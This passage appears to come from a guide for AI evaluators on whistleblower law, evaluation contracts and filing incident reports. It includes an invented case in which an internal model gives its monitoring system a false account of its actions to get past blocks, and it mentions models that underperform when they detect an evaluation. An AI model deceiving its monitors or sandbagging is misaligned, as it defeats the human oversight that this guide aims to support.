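The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers employers in general. Since 2022 its definition of "employee" has included independent contractors who are individuals, do work that furthers the employer's business, and are not employers themselves. A freelancer whom a developer hires to test a model should qualify. An evaluation firm doesn't, because it isn't an individual, and a freelancer who employs an assistant may not either.

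Section 740 also covers more findings than California's general law. It protects a person who reasonably believes that a practice violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The freelancer could therefore report a dangerous capability without identifying a breach of the RAISE Act.

However, the law requires a person who goes to a public body to first make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor at the employer and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the practice. It doesn't set a number of days. The freelancer can skip this step if any of the following applies:

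- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- they reasonably believe that telling the supervisor would lead to concealment or destruction of evidence;
- they reasonably believe that it would lead to physical harm;
- they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem;
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor.

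The notice should go to someone with the power to fix the problem, and the freelancer should keep a copy. If the finding is a critical safety incident, the notice can also start the developer's 72-hour reporting period. The notice rule applies to a person who volunteers a report to a public body, but not to someone who answers questions in an investigation that a public body has already opened.

Employees of evaluation firms have weaker protection from retaliation in New York than in California. Section 740 protects disclosures about a practice "of the employer", so a New York evaluation firm that fires an employee for reporting a developer's dangerous model can argue that the report concerned another company. The employee could answer that their own firm took part in the practice, for example by signing a misleading summary of its tests, but that will rarely be true.

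### Whom the Illinois Act protects

The Illinois Act follows California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, describes a ban on contracts and retaliation that would stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. The summary mentions no similar protection for outside evaluators. From 2028, developers must hire outside auditors, who may have to rely on their contracts for protection if they report a serious violation to the Attorney General.

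According to Morrison Foerster, the Act also creates no private right to sue. A covered employee who loses their job may therefore depend on the Attorney General or on the state's older Whistleblower Act. The Whistleblower Act protects employees who report violations or substantial dangers, and its definition of "employee" can include some contractors. But like New York's law, it covers the employer's own practices, so it probably doesn't help an evaluation firm's employee who reports a developer.

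### The federal immunity for trade secrets

Test results, system prompts and details of a model's safeguards can all be trade secrets. A federal law, section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, protects people who disclose such secrets to the government under certain conditions. It prevents both civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if:

1. an individual makes the disclosure;
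2. they make it in confidence to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer;
3. their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The immunity covers contractors as well as employees, which makes it more useful to evaluators than most state whistleblower laws. An evaluation firm gets no immunity for a report in its own name, so a report that contains trade secrets is safer coming from an individual. That person can first show the documents to a lawyer and ask whether the finding counts as a suspected violation.

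The third condition can leave a report of an evaluator's most alarming result unprotected. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model gives expert-level help with making a nerve agent. The developer has said nothing about this publicly, its framework allows it to keep studying such a model internally, and no American law seems to forbid the capability. If the evaluator sends the confidential test results to Cal OES, the developer can argue that the report didn't concern a suspected violation, so the immunity doesn't apply.

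But if the developer states in a report published in March that no test found such help, the evaluator then has reason to suspect a false statement about catastrophic risk, and the February results are the evidence. They can send those results to the Attorney General in confidence, solely to report the suspected violation. If the developer says nothing false, the evaluator can still take the result to one of the developer's covered employees.

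The immunity covers only claims under trade-secret law, so a developer could still sue over the same report for breach of the confidentiality agreement. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce an agreement that would hide a violation from the authorities, but they decide this case by case. California also lets defendants ask a court to dismiss a lawsuit early if it arises from a statement to a government body. The developer would then have to show that its claim had a reasonable chance of success.

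The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's trade-secret claim at the start because it didn't yet have the facts to decide whether the immunity applied. An evaluator can prepare for this by keeping a list of every document they disclosed, who received it and which violation it helps to show.

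A contract that governs trade secrets should mention the immunity in the federal trade-secret law. If a developer's contract with an individual contractor leaves it out, the developer can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under that law. Mentioning the immunity doesn't expand it, so a contract that only repeats it doesn't permit reports about dangers that break no law.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

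The best-known embedded evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their publications, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

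These terms are better for METR than the earlier ones. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication of the review and redact any part of it, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But a company's right to veto or redact a report can influence what an evaluator writes even if the company doesn't use it. Evaluators can at least disclose whether redactions affected a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

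Redactions can also keep information from public authorities. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the published report left out some confidential information. When a committee of Britain's House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version, the company refused. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, said in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to verify.

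The committee's chair answered the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), which asked Anthropic to share the report confidentially by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it secret. The same argument applies to regulators, most of which have rules for handling confidential reports. But the committee isn't a regulator, and it asked Anthropic rather than METR, so the exchange doesn't settle whether METR itself may give a regulator the full text.

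Neither Anthropic nor METR is known to have published a clause on this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that embedded evaluators "report incidents", without specifying to whom. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

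Critics doubt that the arrangement can work without legal force. A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The right to publish partly answers this objection, since expelling METR just before a critical report would attract attention. But publicity is a weak safeguard for a confidential report to a regulator, because the public wouldn't know METR had made one.

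### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A delay does more harm with some findings than with others. If a report describes a working method for stealing a model's weights, a few weeks' delay gives OpenAI time to fix the problem. If it shows that a model due out on Friday lacks a promised safeguard, the same delay could make the report too late to affect the release. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid both exposing the theft method and missing the release, but OpenAI isn't known to have published a term that allows one.

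Under both companies' arrangements, a right to publish may not include a right to report. A contract might let METR publish a redacted paper but require it to keep the unredacted version confidential from everyone, including the Attorney General. Whistleblower law and the trade-secret immunity might still protect an individual who sent the Attorney General the unredacted version, but that person would be relying on a legal defence rather than clear permission.

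### A clause that preserves the right to report

Many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. That exception covers a reply to a subpoena, but not a voluntary report, and no law described here requires an outside evaluator to report. Evaluators should therefore ask for express permission before starting work. A clause could read:

> Nothing in this or any other agreement or policy prevents the Evaluator or its current or former staff and subcontractors from informing a public authority or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law or a serious risk to public safety connected with the Developer's models. They do not need consent and do not have to notify the Developer first. They may include confidential information that they reasonably believe the authority needs. The Developer will not end or reduce access, payment or future work because of such a report. Its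 rights to redact or delay publications do not apply to the report.

The phrase "a serious risk to public safety" fills the main gap in American law by covering capabilities that are dangerous but lawful. Naming the evaluation firm as well as its staff lets the firm report in its own name. The contract should define "public authority" to include the European Commission and its AI Office, because an American court might otherwise assume the parties meant only American agencies.

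A developer could reasonably worry that an evaluator would email a regulator instructions for making a weapon or stealing a model. The parties can require the evaluator to send such details only through a secure channel and to label them as hazardous. They shouldn't let the developer approve the contents, since this would restore the veto that the clause removes.

The promise to keep access open is the hardest part to enforce, because a developer can nearly always find another reason to end a contract. Requiring written reasons and a minimum notice period of, say, 60 days would make retaliation slower and easier to prove. Embedded evaluators could also lose their evidence. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic gave METR's team company equipment, and Koivula and Koch warn whistleblowers that employers may monitor such devices and cut off access suddenly. The contract should let embedded evaluators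 keep a secure copy of their own notes, perhaps with an outside lawyer.

The evaluation firm's contracts and policies for its own staff need the same exception. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they discuss it by codename. Such rules protect developers' secrets, but they also make an anonymous report easier to trace and can leave a worried researcher with few people to ask for advice. A firm with similar rules should name a lawyer whom staff can talk to about any project.

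If a developer refuses the full clause, the evaluator could offer to notify the developer at the same time as the authority, or to report only to named offices. Limiting the clause to suspected violations of law would be a much larger concession, because in the United States it would exclude most of the dangerous results that evaluators are likely to find.

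## Filing a report: a worked case

The following case is invented. A large frontier developer in San Francisco has an office in New York and has signed the EU's code of practice. It sells one version of its model in the EU and uses a newer version internally. The same system monitors both. An evaluator from a Californian evaluation firm works inside the developer under a contract between the two companies.

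On Tuesday 5 January 2027, staff in the New York office use the internal model for routine programming. The model gives the monitoring system a false account of its actions, and so completes steps that the system would have blocked. Nobody is hurt. On Thursday 7 January, the evaluator reviews logs and notices that two sets of records do not match.

The evaluator should now check the contract, take legal advice, notify the developer in writing, choose the reporting channels, file the report and follow up, in that order unless there is an emergency. If the model had switched off an alarm at a chemical plant, for example, the evaluator would need to call the emergency services first.

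### The contract and the lawyer

On the day of the discovery, the evaluator writes down which logs don't match, the times, the model version and how the discrepancy was found. The contract forbids taking logs off the company's systems, so the evaluator notes their reference numbers instead. The evaluator also searches the developer's register of tests and finds no entry for 5 January.

On Friday 8 January the evaluator consults a lawyer. AIWI recommends doing this before contacting the AI Office and offers to put insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free, even if the insiders want to stay anonymous.

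The contract allows the evaluator to report "suspected violations of law" to public authorities, including the European Commission. The lawyer sees a problem with this wording, because a developer can have a critical safety incident without breaking the law. Until the developer misses a reporting deadline or breaches some other duty, the contract may not allow an incident report that contains confidential information. The federal trade-secret immunity may not apply either, because it also requires a suspected violation. The lawyer therefore advises notifying the developer first and seeing whether it reports the incident itself. If the contract also allowed reports of serious risks to public safety, the evaluator could file with all the regulators at once.

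The lawyer also finds that the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives examples of a healthy risk culture. One is not retaliating against people who tell authorities about systemic risks they learned of through work for the signatory. This is only an example in a voluntary code, but it seems to cover embedded evaluators, and the evaluator can quote it to the developer.

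### Written notice to the developer

At noon New York time on Monday 11 January, the evaluator emails the developer's head of safety and the person responsible for incident reports. The email:

- lists the log entries and explains how they conflict;
- explains why the event meets each of the four conditions for a deception incident;
- asks whether the sessions were part of a test;
- asks whether the developer will report the event, and to whom;
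- asks the developer to preserve the logs.

The last request matters because companies often overwrite logs. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, the Commission wants providers to track relevant information before an incident occurs, because that information can easily be lost by the time they learn of the incident.

The email can start the developer's own reporting deadlines, and it proves what the developer knew and when. Both points would be easier to dispute after a phone call.

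One drawback of giving notice is that the developer learns who found the problem. If the evaluator needed to stay anonymous, or had reason to fear that someone would delete the logs, the lawyer might recommend going to the AI Office first. But the state deadlines might then not start, since the developer might not know about the event.

### When the developer's deadlines start

The table assumes that the email contained enough facts to start each period.

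| Rule | What starts the period | Deadline in this case | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough facts to reasonably believe it did | Noon on Thursday 14 January | Whether the email contained enough facts |
| Illinois: 72 hours | Learning enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The same moment, 11 a.m. in Chicago | Whether the email contained enough facts |
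| California: 15 days | Discovering the incident | Tuesday 26 January | Whether reading the email counts as discovering the incident |
| All three states: 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Noon on Tuesday 12 January, if there were such a risk | Whether the danger is imminent |
| EU code: 5 days | Learning that the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | Saturday 16 January, if this was such a breach | Whether the event was a serious cybersecurity breach |

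The evaluator could argue that the periods began earlier. If one of the developer's engineers had seen and understood an alert on 5 January, the New York and Illinois deadlines would have been 8 January. The evaluator's own discovery on 7 January probably didn't start the periods, because the evaluator doesn't work for the developer.

If the developer finishes an internal review on 19 January and only then concludes that an incident occurred, it could argue that the reporting period starts that day, giving it until 22 January in New York and 3 February in California. The text published by the New York State Senate doesn't specify which of the two starting points applies when they differ, but the argument is weak there because it would make the "reasonable belief" wording almost pointless. The argument isn't available in Illinois, where the General Assembly included only the reasonable-belief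 test. It is strongest in California, because the section on incident reports, reproduced by Counsel Stack, doesn't explain what "discovering" means.

The developer could also deny that the event was a critical safety incident, in which case no state deadline would start. If the internal model fell below the states' computing threshold, the developer would have no duty to report, although California and Illinois encourage voluntary reports about smaller models.

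### What the code of practice requires

The five-day deadline may depend on exactly what the model did. The code's definition of exfiltrating model weights covers "access or transfer", so a model that reached its own weights in secure storage might trigger the deadline even if it didn't copy them. The evaluator should check the logs for such access. This reading is open to dispute because the code's criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out.

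If the model didn't reach the weights, the event may still be a "near miss", which the code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The code lists a near miss involving "the model or a similar model" as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report. A near miss with the internal version could therefore require an update about the version on sale, so the evaluator doesn't have to settle whether the AI Act covers the internal version.

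The update has no fixed deadline. The developer must complete it within a reasonable time and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. A slow approval process could therefore delay the update by weeks.

### Choosing the channels and filing dates

On Wednesday 13 January the developer replies that the sessions were not a test. It accepts that the model misled the monitoring system but denies that this materially increased catastrophic risk, and says it won't report the event. Once the deadline passes at noon on Thursday, the evaluator has reason to suspect a violation of New York and Illinois law.

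On Friday 15 January the evaluator files with:

- DIGIT and the Attorney General in New York;
- the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General in Illinois;
- the AI Office, through the Whistleblower Tool.

The evaluator has to wait to file in California, because the developer's deadline there doesn't pass until the end of 26 January. It files with Cal OES and the Attorney General the next day. The narrow contract causes this delay, which would be hard to defend if the model were still misleading the monitoring system every day. In that case, the lawyer should look for another violation to report at once, such as a breach of the developer's framework.

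The evaluator files each report as an individual, with the evaluation firm's support, to keep access to the Whistleblower Tool and the trade-secret immunity.

### The short statement for the states

For New York, an outline of the four required items might read:

> Date: 5 January 2027, during three work sessions.
>
> Why it qualifies: The model gave its developer's monitoring system a false account of its actions to complete steps that the system would have blocked. The developer has confirmed in writing that this was not a test. The developer's framework treats loss of control of this model as a catastrophic risk and relies on this system to prevent it. This incident shows that the model can mislead the system.
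>
> What happened: During routine programming, the model recorded permitted steps instead of those it had taken. I found the discrepancy on 7 January and notified the developer in writing at noon on 11 January. I know of no injuries or damage.
>
> Internal use: Yes, by staff in the developer's New York office.

The sentence about the framework matters most because the developer disputes only that catastrophic risk increased. It uses the developer's own description of the danger, which makes the link to that risk harder to deny. Without that sentence, an official might see only a programming tool that kept inaccurate records.

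In the copies for the Attorneys General, the evaluator should add the date each deadline passed and state that the developer has refused to report. The developer may have changed its mind and reported without the evaluator knowing, so the evaluator should ask each office to check.

### The fuller account for the AI Office

The Whistleblower Tool accepts supporting documents, so the EU report can be longer. The Commission's template for providers' serious-incident reports is a good guide, although an evaluator doesn't have to use it. The template's nine items include the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and the provider's response. Providers can leave the cause and any wider pattern for later reports, and so can the evaluator.

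Adapted for this case, the report would contain:

1. the evaluator's connection to the provider, described as work inside the company under a contract;
2. the internal model's version, its relation to the version on sale in the EU, and the monitoring system they share;
3. the events in order, with times;
4. the harm, which is none so far as the evaluator knows, and what could have happened;
5. the evidence, who holds it, and the reference numbers of the logs;
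6. the notice to the developer and its reply;
7. the legal provisions that the developer may have breached;
8. what the evaluator doesn't know, such as whether the version on sale behaves in the same way;
9. the documents that the AI Office should request, and the date of any planned release.

The main provision in this case is Article 55(1)(b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The developer's refusal to reconsider the risk after its monitoring failed suggests a breach of that duty. Article 55(1)(d), on cybersecurity, is relevant only if the model got into systems or files that the developer should have secured. The evaluator should cite Article 55(1)(c), on reporting serious incidents, only if there is reason to think one happened.

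### What to leave out

The evaluator shouldn't describe exactly how the model misled the monitoring system, because someone who obtained the report could use the method against other companies with similar software. The evaluator can instead say in the report that they know the method and will supply it through a secure channel if the authority needs it.

Logs of ordinary work also contain other people's information, such as engineers' names, customers' documents and passwords. A first report can refer to an engineer as "Engineer A", and it should never include passwords. An evaluator who wants to stay anonymous should also check attached files, because many programs store the author's name in a document.

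Guesses about the model's motives are also best left out. Officials can check the logs to confirm the fact that "the model recorded steps it had not taken." If the report adds that "the model was planning to escape," the developer could easily attack that theory, which might distract from the evidence.

### Following up

According to the timetable Pingen reports, the AI Office should confirm receipt by 26 January, decide by 4 February whether it has authority to handle the report, and give feedback by about 15 April, or by mid-July in exceptional cases.

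In this invented case, the Office keeps to the timetable. In February it asks through the tool's inbox whether the version on sale uses the same monitoring system, and the evaluator says it does. In April it tells the evaluator that it has requested documents from the developer. New York and Illinois never reply, and California's Attorney General sends only an acknowledgement. In May the developer replaces the monitoring system. The evaluator never finds out whether any of the reports led to the change.

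### How filings fail

| Failure | How it shows | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong channel, such as the Complaint Tool for a breach of Article 55 | The AI Office replies that the complaint is outside its remit | File again through the Whistleblower Tool |
| Risk described as an incident | The only date in the report is the date of a test, or the statement describes only what the model could do | Look for a false statement or broken framework to report to the Attorney General; otherwise try the AI Office or a covered employee |
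| No legal provision named | Staff ask which rule the developer broke, or treat the report as general information | Send a short addition that matches each fact to a provision |
| Organisation files where only individuals qualify | Staff ask who is professionally connected to the provider, or reject the report | An employee or director files in their own name and mentions the earlier report |
| Silence after filing | A promised date passes without a message, or the authority never promised a reply | Send a dated reminder to the AI Office; in the states, write to the Attorney General |

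An evaluator who files through the wrong channel may not realize it at first. The reference number from the European Commission's AI Act Complaint Tool confirms only that the complaint arrived, and the AI Office may still reject it. By then the evaluator has given their name, so filing again through the Whistleblower Tool won't fully restore their anonymity.

In California, it is easy to mistakenly describe a risk as an incident, because the portal's web page, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, lists no option for a general safety concern. Someone with an alarming test result might choose "critical safety incident" as the closest option.

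A report about a general-purpose model may go to the wrong team if it cites Article 73 of the EU AI Act. An evaluator who searches for EU guidance on serious incidents may find the Commission's draft on that article, but the draft is for high-risk AI systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. An evaluator who cites the wrong article can correct it in a follow-up message without rewriting the report.

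An evaluator who has heard nothing from the AI Office may have missed its reply. Anonymous whistleblowers should save their login details for the tool's inbox and check it on the dates when replies are due. If nothing has arrived by then, the evaluator should send a reminder that quotes the promised date and repeats any urgent fact, such as a planned release.

The states haven't promised to reply, so the evaluator can infer little from not hearing back from them. A reminder is most useful when it includes new information. In this case, the evaluator could write again if the developer published a report claiming that its monitoring had never failed.

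### If the behaviour appeared only in a test

Suppose the model had misled the monitoring system only in a test that the evaluator designed to see whether it would, and the ordinary logs contained nothing similar. The states' exclusion for such evaluations would then apply, so the event would not be a critical safety incident. The public incident forms in California, New York and Illinois would not be suitable, and the evaluator's email would not start any state deadline.

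The evaluator can still use the Whistleblower Tool. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk has no exclusion for tests, and the code's definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. The evaluator's report should explain what the test shows about the model's likely behaviour in real use, because the developer will probably argue that the test was artificial.

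The evaluator can also complain to the Attorneys General if the result reveals a breach. For example, the developer's framework might require it to suspend internal use of any model that misleads its monitoring in a test. If staff are still using the model two weeks after the evaluator reported the result, the developer has probably broken that commitment. In Illinois, the duty to follow a framework doesn't start until 2028, so the complaint should go to California and New York. If there is no breach, the evaluator can still show the result to one of the developer's covered employees in California or Illinois.

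Two more routes go through the developer. The evaluator can ask it to include the test in its next quarterly summary to the states on catastrophic risk from internal use, though the developer may decide that a summary doesn't need that much detail.

The other route is the Model Report. The developer can reasonably deny that a contained test was a near miss, since no serious incident could have followed, but the code's grounds for updating a Model Report also include evidence that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate. If the developer later sells the internal version in the EU, its Model Report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any record of the model's actions that materially informs the understanding of a risk. The evaluator should identify the sessions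 in which the model misled the monitoring system, because five random samples could easily miss them.
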